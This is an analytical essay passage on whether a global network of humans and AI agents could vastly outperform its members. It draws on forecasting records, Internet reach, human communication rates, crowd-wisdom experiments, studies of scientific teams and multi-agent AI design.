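These limits rule out omniscience, but a system could still solve many practical problems. A delivery company can use a good route even though finding the shortest one may be infeasible. Fortnow writes that we are running out of real-world problems for which we would still need P = NP, and asks what, apart from breaking codes, it would let anyone do that they can't do by other means today. A system can also avoid a limit by changing the problem. It can't tell a farmer whether it will hail on a particular afternoon three months from now, but it could design a cheap greenhouse to protect the crop.

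The room for improvement depends heavily on the task. An unlimited mind would have little to add to the 2024 method for multiplying matrices, or to next week's weather forecast. It might add an enormous amount in medicine or materials, where nobody has shown that we are near a limit. So "vastly beyond us" can't be true of everything, and a forecaster who uses the phrase ought to say which tasks it covers.

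### Do people always underestimate AI?

Proponents can answer that people have kept setting their expectations of AI too low, and recent evidence supports them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

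Todd was more optimistic than most and still underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. He predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids, in September 2026. In January 2026, Gasarch expected another well-known conjecture to take ten to twenty years to resolve, but it took seven months.

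The forecasting record is less one-sided for other periods and subjects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close. Forecasters expected AI to score 40 per cent on FrontierMath and it scored 40.7, but their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back six years later at a survey of 352 experts and judged it "just right". Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, which was too early. Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and jobs by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

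A more general fault is overconfidence. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right. This is a reason to take extreme outcomes in both directions more seriously.

We can use past underestimates to adjust a forecast by a definite amount. Suppose forecasters expected some ability to double every year and it doubled every six months. Over ten years they would have predicted a 1,024-fold increase and seen one of about a million. Next time they should use the shorter doubling time, which is a very large correction but still gives a definite number. The misses that Todd counted are also not independent. He traces many of his own to one question, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and says that his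 forecasts improved once he corrected for it. Experts have also sometimes expected too much, as when many thought the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2. If someone answers every prediction by saying that the truth will be stranger still, no outcome could count against their forecast.

### A version that could fail

A proponent could make the claim testable as follows. In 2027, panels in twenty fields, at least half of them outside mathematics and computing, would each choose ten problems that leading institutions have tried and failed to solve for ten years. The panels would agree in advance what counts as a solution, then list every approach they think might work and seal the list. The forecast would be that by 2037 the network will have solved at least half the problems in at least fifteen of the fields, and that its best single member, working alone, could not have done so. For comparison,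 OpenAI's October release settled 372 open problems, under 10 per cent of those the AI had attempted, according to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026).

Success would show that the network far exceeded existing institutions. Showing that it had also gone beyond what experts could picture would require most of the winning approaches to be missing from the sealed lists. Testing whether it had gone beyond human understanding would be harder. Specialists would study the solutions for two years, with all the teaching the network could provide, and then predict what would go wrong if someone changed a particular step. If they predicted this correctly, the network would still be within our understanding, though vastly more capable than we are.

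## How much of the world one network can reach

A planetary network can outdo its best member only if it reaches the others. The argument's first premise is that one network will reach most minds and much of the physical world. At least for minds, this is much closer to true now than when Heylighen began writing about it in the 1990s.

### Who is connected

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, use the Internet. The number offline fell from 2.1 billion to 2 billion in a year. Connecting everyone at that pace would take another twenty years, but the figures are rounded, so the true pace could be quite different.

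Lack of a signal explains few of those 2 billion. About 97 per cent of people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, which leaves out roughly 250 million. So about seven in eight of the people offline could get a signal if they had a suitable phone, the money and the skills. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan typically costs 6.1 per cent of average income, against 1.2 per cent worldwide. ITU's other figures also differ greatly between rich and poor countries:

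| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People using the Internet | 93% | 32% |
| People aged 10 or over who own a mobile phone | Over 95% | 57% |
| People within reach of 5G | 86% | 4% |
| Monthly mobile data per subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

With 3.4 GB of data a month, a person can send more than a thousand photographs of blighted leaves. A poor farmer who is online at all can therefore take part, though she couldn't stream video from her fields all day.

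Far fewer people use AI. Microsoft estimates that 18.8 per cent of people aged 15 to 64, or about a billion people, used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The share was 33 per cent in the United States, 64.3 per cent in Singapore and over 70 per cent in the United Arab Emirates. It averaged 28.8 per cent in the Global North and 16.2 per cent in the Global South. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the previous quarter's averages at 27.5 and 15.4 per cent. The gap grew slightly in percentage points, but people in the North remained about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as those in the South.

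Income explains much of the difference. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP, and Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* adds that the gap widens sharply in countries where GDP per person is below $20,000. Language matters too. People in Malawi and Laos, most of whom speak languages with little digital text, use AI less than their income and Internet access would predict.

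Microsoft's researchers make these estimates by scaling up activity on the company's own products to whole populations. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that they are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, and China is large enough to make the world total less certain too. The estimates also measure use rather than contribution, so the billion includes someone who asks a chatbot for a soup recipe and adds no knowledge to the network.

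### What divides the network

Internet users aren't all on the same network. China has about 1.1 billion of them, and its government blocks Google, Facebook and, since 2019, every language edition of Wikipedia, which was Heylighen's main example of strangers building something together. Plenty still crosses the border, including scientific papers and software. If nothing did, 29 per cent of all possible pairs of Internet users would be unable to talk, though only 17 per cent of users live in China. Most pairs have nothing to tell each other anyway, but a firewall also separates the few who do, and nobody knows beforehand who they are.

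Ownership divides the network within countries too. Companies keep private most of what they learn from their customers and their failed experiments, and the public web is becoming less open. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that in about a year, website owners had barred AI companies' crawlers from 28 per cent of the text from the most important sources in C4, a widely used collection of text for training AI. Some barriers are worth keeping, since few patients would want a network to read their medical records just because it might learn something. Hospitals can learn from one another's records while keeping them private if each trains a shared model on its own computers and exchanges only the changes to the model, but they have to agree on the project first.

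Governments have begun to divide the supply of AI as well. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot, one of these laboratories, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

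China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Someone in Brazil could therefore keep using a restricted Chinese model online, but its developer might need permission to install it in a Brazilian data centre. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases.

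Both measures make it harder to share the most capable machines, but neither stops people from talking to each other. The limits on sharing machines matter more if AI agents do most of the work, as Evans and colleagues expect. The most likely result is a few large networks that trade papers, open models and goods but don't share their best systems. Any one of these networks could still include a billion people, so this split would weaken the case for a single global brain more than the case for a collective superintelligence.

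### What one person can add

Zheng and Meister (2024), two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that a person can contribute about 10 bits of information per second through deliberate behaviour. The journal *Neuron* published their paper, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, in 2025. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The estimate counts only differences that matter to a task. In typing, for example, it counts which key a person presses but not how hard they press it, because only the choice of key changes the text.

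A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, which is ten letters a second at five letters a word. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that each letter of English carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. A letter chosen at random from the alphabet's 26 would carry almost five bits, but English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter.

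Meister told The Transmitter that perception is about as slow as movement when measured separately, which counters the objection that only our fingers are slow. In blindfolded speedcubing, for example, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits per second.

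Other tasks in the survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorising strings of ones and zeros to 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Speech is listed at both 13 and 39, probably because the higher estimate allows for less of the predictability of language. So 10 is a rough figure, and a few tens would be just as defensible. Either is tiny compared with the roughly one billion bits per second that reach the eyes.

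Critics mostly object to what the estimate leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it ignores the unconscious signals we use to stand, walk or recover when we trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Paradromics, which develops brain implants, calculates that describing posture alone takes about 465 bits per second if each of 14 groups of joints can take ten positions and changes ten times a second. This is too high, since joints mostly move smoothly and together, but the real figure could easily exceed 10 bits per second.

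The narrower measure seems more useful for a network, because a colleague on another continent can use your decision to turn left but has little use for the angle of your ankle.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, raises the harder question of whether people have a faster inner stream of plans and meanings that speech and typing fail to capture. Nobody has measured such a stream. Zheng and Meister doubt it exists, and predict that a brain implant would let its owner communicate at about 10 bits per second, which a telephone can already handle. If they are right, Turchin's plan to connect people's nervous systems would speed up communication very little. Implants would still help people who can't speak or move.

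### Ten gigabytes a second

If all 8.3 billion people contributed 10 bits per second around the clock, they would produce 83 billion bits, or about 10 gigabytes, every second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, reads data from its memory at more than 300 times that rate.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the chip spends much of its time rereading the same numbers, whereas Zheng and Meister removed everything repetitive from the human figure. If we counted what people's eyes take in, humanity would match about 300,000 such chips. A fairer comparison is how much text each produces. Suppose a chip serves many users at once and produces 5,000 words a second in total. By the typist's measure that is 25,000 bits per second, as much as 2,500 people, so about 3.3 million chips could write as much as everyone on Earth.

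Even so, bits measure how unpredictable a message is, not how valuable it is. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test computer took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to a back door that someone had hidden in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. The back door could have given the attacker access to a huge number of servers. Even if the chance of such an observation on a given day was one in a billion, reporting it would take only 30 bits, which a typist could send in three seconds. Millions of chips generating text about computer security would not have produced that report, because the fact was not yet in their data.

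Jiang gives another reason why a few bits can convey a lot. Speakers share a language, a history and a situation, so a short sentence can call up much that the listener already knows. A neighbour who hears "It's the same blight as last year" knows what to spray and when, but a stranger learns almost nothing. People who share little background have to spell out much more, which makes a worldwide network less efficient than a village. AI could help by supplying the missing background.

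The low rate at which humans communicate is a bigger problem for receiving messages than for sending them. If all 6.3 billion Internet users wrote for one second, one person would need about 200 years to read the result at the speed they wrote it. Freund's warning reached security experts because he sent it to a mailing list they read. On a network that reaches everyone, people would depend on machines to choose what they see.

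### How fast the whole can act

Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The far side of the Earth is 20,000 kilometres away along the surface, so a message takes at least 0.1 seconds to get there and the reply takes as long again. If every step of a process needs such an exchange, the process can run at no more than five steps a second. Real cables take detours, which slows the process further. Sending light through a vacuum instead of glass would raise the limit only to about 7.5 steps a second.

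A delay of a fifth of a second hardly matters to people, who take longer than that to answer an email. But it greatly slows a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before. If the calculation has a billion steps, a chip that performs ten million steps a second finishes it in 100 seconds. If every step had to wait a fifth of a second for an answer from the other side of the world, the same calculation would take more than six years.

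Distance barely slows work on problems that divide into independent parts. A laboratory screening ten million molecules by simulation can send each computer a list in the morning and collect the results at night, and the distance adds a fraction of a second to the day's work. Researchers can also redesign some problems to need fewer exchanges between computers. Chips that train an AI model together normally share their results after every small adjustment to the model. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues (2023) let separate groups of chips make hundreds of adjustments between exchanges. On fairly small language models, this worked as well as the usual method, with 500 times less communication.

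A planetary network would probably run its fastest computations inside single data centres and compare the results across the world more slowly. That would be fine for most science and engineering, but it would give an advantage to whoever owns the largest data centres. On tasks with long chains of steps, a single site could work faster than the rest of the planet.

### Contact with the physical world

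Heylighen expected a network to beat a machine cut off from the world because the network's members keep testing ideas against reality. Billions of people with phones can indeed observe a great deal. Google, for example, uses the motion sensors in Android phones to detect earthquakes. One phone can't distinguish a tremor from a slammed door, but thousands can if they shake in the order that a spreading tremor would reach them. Strong shaking takes about half a minute to travel 100 kilometres, so a warning can easily arrive first. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Allen, Barski et al., 2025) reports that the system has detected earthquakes in 98 countries and helped raise the number of people with access to early warnings from 250 million in 2019 to 2.5 billion.

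When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Turkey in February 2023, phones in Google's alert network detected it, but Google's software badly underestimated its size and sent only 469 of its most urgent alerts. Google's researchers later reran the event with improved software and found that it would have sent ten million. The network already had the reach and the data to warn far more people than it did.

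Acting on the world is slower than sensing it. Kelly's objection to "thinkism" was that many answers don't exist until someone runs the experiment. In 1988, for example, the biologist Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of *E. coli* to watch them evolve. It took until 2003, some 31,500 generations, for one of them to gain the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which this species normally can't do. Van Hofwegen and colleagues reported in 2016 that by selecting directly for this ability, they had obtained it in as few as twelve generations. Their question was narrower than Lenski's, since he wanted to see what evolution would do without such direct selection.

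Construction also takes time, even for companies with plenty of money and expertise. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, after announcing a delay because it couldn't find enough workers experienced in installing the equipment. A network could have found such workers anywhere in the world, but they would still have had to travel to Arizona. Other projects go much faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days, partly because it moved into an empty factory and bought chips that had already been made.

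A network with global reach could speed up some parts of a medical trial but not others. In January 2020 Moderna and US government scientists settled on the design of a Covid-19 vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorised it eleven months later. The main trial had some 30,000 volunteers, and the researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease. The main analysis included 196 cases. With ten times as many volunteers, cases would have built up about ten times as fast, so a network that could enrol people all over the world would have saved months. But the two doses were four weeks apart, and regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the second, so that part would have taken about three months however many people enrolled.

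## Whether larger groups of people solve harder problems

The forecast holds only if combining people's judgments keeps producing better answers as the group grows. Reaching billions of people would matter much less if together they could solve only the problems that a few thousand already can. In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet proved that larger groups do produce better answers in one simple case, a majority vote on a question with two possible answers.

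### The mathematics of pooling

Suppose each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right and their mistakes are independent. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), a total of about 65 per cent. With 11 voters the chance is about 75 per cent, and with 101 it is about 98 per cent.

If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, larger groups do better because extra voters in a close vote are more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one. A majority that leads by one vote has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and two extra voters overturn it only if both vote the other way. They correct a wrong majority with a probability of 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144 and overturn a right one with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096. If voters are right only 40 per cent of the time, these probabilities are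 reversed and a group of 101 picks the right answer about 2 per cent of the time, so adding people to a vote makes a common misconception more likely to win.

Real people's mistakes are seldom independent, because people read the same newspapers and learn from the same textbooks. Statisticians measure this with ρ, the correlation between two people's errors. The average of n people's estimates is then only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Errors that people share don't cancel out, so the effective number of judges can never exceed 1/ρ:

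| People | Effective number if ρ = 0.01 | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 10 |

The formula is exact only for averages of equally good estimates, but votes behave similarly. If a billion voters are each right 60 per cent of the time and their votes have a correlation of 0.1, the majority would be right only about three times in four. Halving the correlation would double the effective number of judges, while adding another seven billion people would barely increase it.

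Hard problems usually need an idea that nobody has had yet. Joining half of one bridge design to half of another is unlikely to produce a bridge that stands up, and a majority would outvote the one engineer who had seen the solution. But a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the answer, and one success is enough if other people recognise it. This is a much better argument for a planetary network than Condorcet's. If each person independently has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the answer, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 0.1 per cent for a thousand people and 63 per cent for a million, and ten million are almost certain to find it.

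A larger group doesn't explore more approaches if its members all try the same ones. Adding people also helps less when a problem demands exceptional ability. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand people is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, the best of a million 4.9 and the best of a billion 6.1, so each thousandfold increase adds less than the one before. Universities and companies already search widely for people of exceptional ability. To solve much harder problems than these institutions do, a network would have to combine partial ideas from people who couldn't solve the problems alone.

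### Does talking make a crowd wiser?

Combining ideas requires people to talk, and talking makes their errors more alike. Suppose two farmers guess the weight of a 100-kilogram pig, one at 80 and the other at 130. Their average, 105, is off by only 5 because they missed in opposite directions. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) applies a theorem to such cases, under which the squared error of the average (25) equals the average squared error of the individuals (650) minus the spread of their guesses (625). If the farmers talk and both settle on 110, each is closer to the truth, but their average is now off by 10 instead of 5.

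*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) found that people nearly always become more accurate after exchanging views, even when the group's estimate gets worse. Members of a global network could therefore be right to feel better informed even as the network's collective estimates became less accurate.

Lorenz and colleagues tested how seeing other people's answers affected the guesses of 144 students in Zurich, in sessions of 12. The students answered six factual questions (such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006) five times each, and earned money for close answers. On two questions they saw no one else's guesses, on two they saw the group's average, and on two they saw every guess. Seeing other people's answers drew the guesses together without significantly reducing the group's error, and it made the students more confident.

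The average that participants saw was sometimes far from the correct answer. Switzerland had 184 people per square kilometre, but a few enormous guesses raised the average first answer to 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues instead judged the groups by the geometric mean, which is much less affected by extreme guesses and was 132 for this question.

Later experiments showed that talking can help. Becker and Brackbill found that exchanging estimates reliably improves a group's accuracy in decentralised networks, where nobody has much more influence than anyone else. Centralised networks made groups less accurate in the same experiment, according to Northwestern University's summary, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* One likely reason is that people who know the subject tend to revise their answers less, so they gradually pull the others towards them in a decentralised network,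 whereas in a centralised one everybody moves towards whoever is in the middle. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key property of a network for this kind of task.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020) found exceptions to that rule in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, which reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the Zurich one. When a few first guesses were far too high, as they were for the Swiss population, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because the outliers then counted for less. When the guesses were more evenly spread, equal influence worked better. A network would therefore have to change who listens to whom from question to question. This might be feasible, since similar questions tend to produce similar patterns of guesses.

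A simpler solution is to let people talk in small, separate groups. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), a live audience of 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers, from twenty people in total, was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. This is better evidence for the value of discussion than for the value of larger groups. The questions also had known answers, so the task was very different from inventing something.

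### Can a group have an IQ?

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave groups a wider range of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in 699 people working in 192 groups of two to five. A single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in the groups' scores in their first study and 44 per cent in their second.

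In the first study, this factor also predicted how well a group played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. Neither the members' average intelligence nor that of the cleverest member predicted it significantly. Across the two studies, groups tended to score higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower if a few people did most of the talking.

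*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for the same factor. How members worked together predicted it about twice as well as their individual skill did. If this is right, it favours the forecast, because changing how people work together is much easier than making them cleverer.

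Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the result. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, report that every independent attempt failed at least partly, while every attempt involving Woolley or her collaborators succeeded. Across the studies they pooled, the factor's correlation with performance on a separate task was 0.26, which explains only about 7 per cent of the variation. About 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect the relationships being tested. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors, roughly knowledge and reasoning, fitted the results better than one. That sample is also small, so I wouldn't treat the finding as a refutation. They also point out that Riedl and colleagues left out other teams' studies, most of which reached different conclusions.

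According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, many people score near the top of the emotion test, so the test may not separate good readers of emotion from average ones.

However, group size matters more to the forecast than the number of factors. None of the groups that Rowe, Hattie and Hester reviewed had more than six members. How five people share a conversation is weak evidence about whether five billion people would solve harder problems than five thousand.

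### Fifty thousand people against Kasparov

Yudkowsky cites a chess game against a much larger group as a sign that human minds combine badly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose each move by online vote. Four young players published recommendations before every vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

Kasparov won, but he wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game. The World Team's tenth move was one that nobody had played in a recorded game. Three years earlier, Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a similar crowd of voters.

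The difference was mostly organisation. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the four official advisers, had found the new tenth move and became the centre of the team's work. She kept a branching record of possible continuations and added suggestions and refutations posted on a public forum. Stronger players, including a Russian grandmaster, began sending her their ideas. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, sometimes against the other three advisers.

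Relying so heavily on one person also made the team fragile. On move 54 Krush recommended a move that turned a drawn position into a lost one, and the voters chose it even though another adviser had suggested a move that would have kept the draw. On move 58 her advice arrived late because of a mix-up over an email, and a weaker move won the vote by 49 per cent to 44.

Yudkowsky is right that 50,000 people together did not match Kasparov. They probably played better than Krush would have alone, though chess programs and the Russian grandmasters helped. It is hard to tell how much the other voters contributed. A few dozen good analysts with the same forum might have played just as well.

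### Distance, team size and crowded fields

Science is a closer match to the forecast. A thousand researchers can form about 500,000 pairs, and a million can form about 500 billion, so a connected world should produce many more new combinations of ideas. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2022, published in *Nature* in 2023), Lin, Frey and Wu asked why the Internet has not had this effect. They compared teams in one city with teams spread across several, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020.

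Their measure of a breakthrough is based on citations. A work counts as disruptive, with a score of up to 1, if later papers cite it but not the earlier work it built on. If they cite both, it counts as developing existing ideas, with a score as low as −1. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017.

The share of papers with a score above zero fell from 28 per cent for teams in one place to 22 per cent for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. Lin and colleagues also examined what each author contributed to about 90,000 papers. The same scientists helped conceive the research 63 per cent of the time when they worked on site and 51 per cent when they worked remotely. Remote teams were especially unlikely to bring their least and most cited members together to develop an idea, so newcomers more often did technical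 work.

However, a score above zero is a weak test of a breakthrough. When Lin and colleagues allowed for differences in field, period, team size and the researchers themselves, the gap shrank to 20.4 against 19.5 per cent. A field would make up for that loss if remote work let it produce 5 per cent more papers. Papers by distant teams also received more citations in their first five years. Distance seems to be a mild handicap, which is perhaps surprising because so much of the early work on an idea happens in conversation.

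Team size seems to affect the kind of work a group produces. In a 2019 *Nature* paper, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans measured how disruptive more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects were. Small teams tended to disrupt their fields, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. Papers by teams of 50 ranked about 70 percentiles lower for disruption than papers by single authors. But some problems need a large team. The paper that announced the first detection of gravitational waves had more than a thousand authors, though the theory it confirmed was one Einstein had published alone a century earlier.

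A planetary network could avoid this problem by consisting of many small teams, but the effects of publishing more papers would be harder to avoid. Johan Chu and James Evans studied about 90 million papers in 241 subjects and reported in 2021 that in fields that publish more papers each year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already famous, and new papers are less likely to become influential. In electrical engineering, the most cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000.

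Chu and Evans argue that researchers who face too many papers fall back on well-known ones. People don't read faster as a field grows, so a good idea from an unknown author competes with more and more others for the same few hours. Fields also get older as they grow, and researchers may have used up the easier ideas, so size is probably not the only cause. Still, connecting everyone would make the competition for attention worse unless something helped people choose what to read.

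### Do AI tools widen science or narrow it?

AI is the obvious candidate for that job, but so far researchers have mostly used it to analyse data. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to pick out the papers that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

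To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of AI papers covered a range 4.63 per cent narrower than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22 per cent less than usual, so there was less of the exchange that builds a new field. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds". The narrowing seems to happen because AI is easiest to use where data are already plentiful. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena may get less attention because there is often little data on them.

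The study compared papers that used AI with papers that did not, and only 0.75 per cent of the papers used it. It therefore shows what might happen to science if most researchers worked this way, but it did not measure a contraction of science as a whole. Most of the AI papers also used methods older than today's language models, and Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Ambitious scientists may have adopted AI first, though AI users' advantage remained when the study compared people with similar early careers.

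Some newer evidence is more favourable. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI tended to be more novel and more cited. Its subject matter was particularly new where researchers had adapted AI to their own field. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hao and colleagues, since every paper in a crowded area can contain something new.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, looked at what biologists did after AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes became available. Basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. Early drug development had not yet shown a similar rise.

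### Could better coordination remove these losses?

Proponents of a global brain can reply that better tools will reduce all these losses. James Evans co-wrote three of the studies of science and also the *Science* article that predicts a vast society of people and AI agents, so he evidently doesn't think the losses rule out such a society. In 2010, Woolley and colleagues asked whether better electronic tools could make groups more intelligent.

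Some evidence suggests that organisation helps. Separate debates improved a crowd's estimates, Krush's record of the analysis helped another crowd play better chess, and Wikipedia's editors build on one another's work without meeting. In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited the readers of his blog to look for a new proof of a known theorem, and they found one within about six weeks, after some 800 comments. Anyone could join, but only 27 people contributed, so this success also shows that a useful group can be small.

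Communication tools alone have a poorer record. Lin and colleagues found that remote teams were less disruptive in every period they studied, including the years after email and video calls became common. These tools make it easier to send a message but do little to help people judge which messages deserve their time. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, quotes a comparison with adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. An AI that had read everything could address the cause of the delay more directly, by telling a plant scientist in Kenya that a chemist in Chile had the missing half of her idea. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, from Evans's research group, proposes AI systems that look for surprises and gather new kinds of data, instead of improving on what scientists already know. Nobody has yet shown that such a system makes a very large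 group better at solving hard problems.

A tool that everyone uses could also make their mistakes more alike. If the errors in a billion people's estimates have a correlation of 0.01 with one another, the average estimate is about as accurate as that of 100 independent judges. If they all consult the same assistant and the correlation rises to 0.1, the average is only as accurate as that of ten. The assistant would then have to cut each person's typical error by about two-thirds to keep the average as accurate as before.

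## Whether larger groups of AI agents solve harder problems

AI agents avoid some of the difficulties that slow down large groups of people. They read quickly, can start without years of training, and don't compete for credit. But they still have to divide the work, share what they find, and notice mistakes. Noticing mistakes is harder for copies of one model because they tend to make the same ones.

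### How a team of agents works

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a common design. A lead agent reads the user's question, plans the work and stores the plan, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. It then starts three to five subagents and gives each one an objective, a format for its answer and clear limits on what to cover. The subagents search the web at the same time and send back what they find. The lead agent combines their results, starts more subagents if something is missing, and then passes the report to another agent, which adds the citations.

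In one test, Anthropic asked a team of AI agents and a single agent to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team divided up the work and found the names, while the single agent made one search after another and did not. On Anthropic's internal research test, the team did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent running the same model as the team's leader. But some early versions of the team started 50 subagents for a simple question, and in one case two subagents researched the same supply chains while a third read about a chip shortage from four years before.

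Anthropic measures its agents' computing use in tokens, the pieces of text (usually a little shorter than a word) that a model reads and writes. Single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat. Teams used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. On a test of finding obscure facts, the number of tokens accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in results, so much of the team's advantage may come from using more tokens. Splitting the work does make it easier to make use of more tokens, because each subagent can read different material within its own limit on how much text it can consider at once.

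### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the steps of a job that must be done in order limit how much extra workers can speed it up. If those steps make up a share s of the work, N workers can finish at most 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as one. Suppose a job takes one agent 1,000 hours, and 50 of those hours (5 per cent) are steps that must be done in order. Ten agents would finish in 145 hours and a thousand in about 51. Even a billion agents would need at least 50 hours, so the job can't be done more than 20 times as fast.

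Amdahl's law assumes that coordination is free. If each agent instead added just 0.1 per cent of the original job in meetings and messages, the best team would have about 30 members, and a thousand agents would be slower than one:

| Agents | Speed-up if coordination is free | Speed-up if each agent adds 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 times | 6.5 times |
| 30 | 12.2 times | 9.0 times |
| 100 | 16.8 times | 6.3 times |
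| 1,000 | 19.6 times | 0.95 times |

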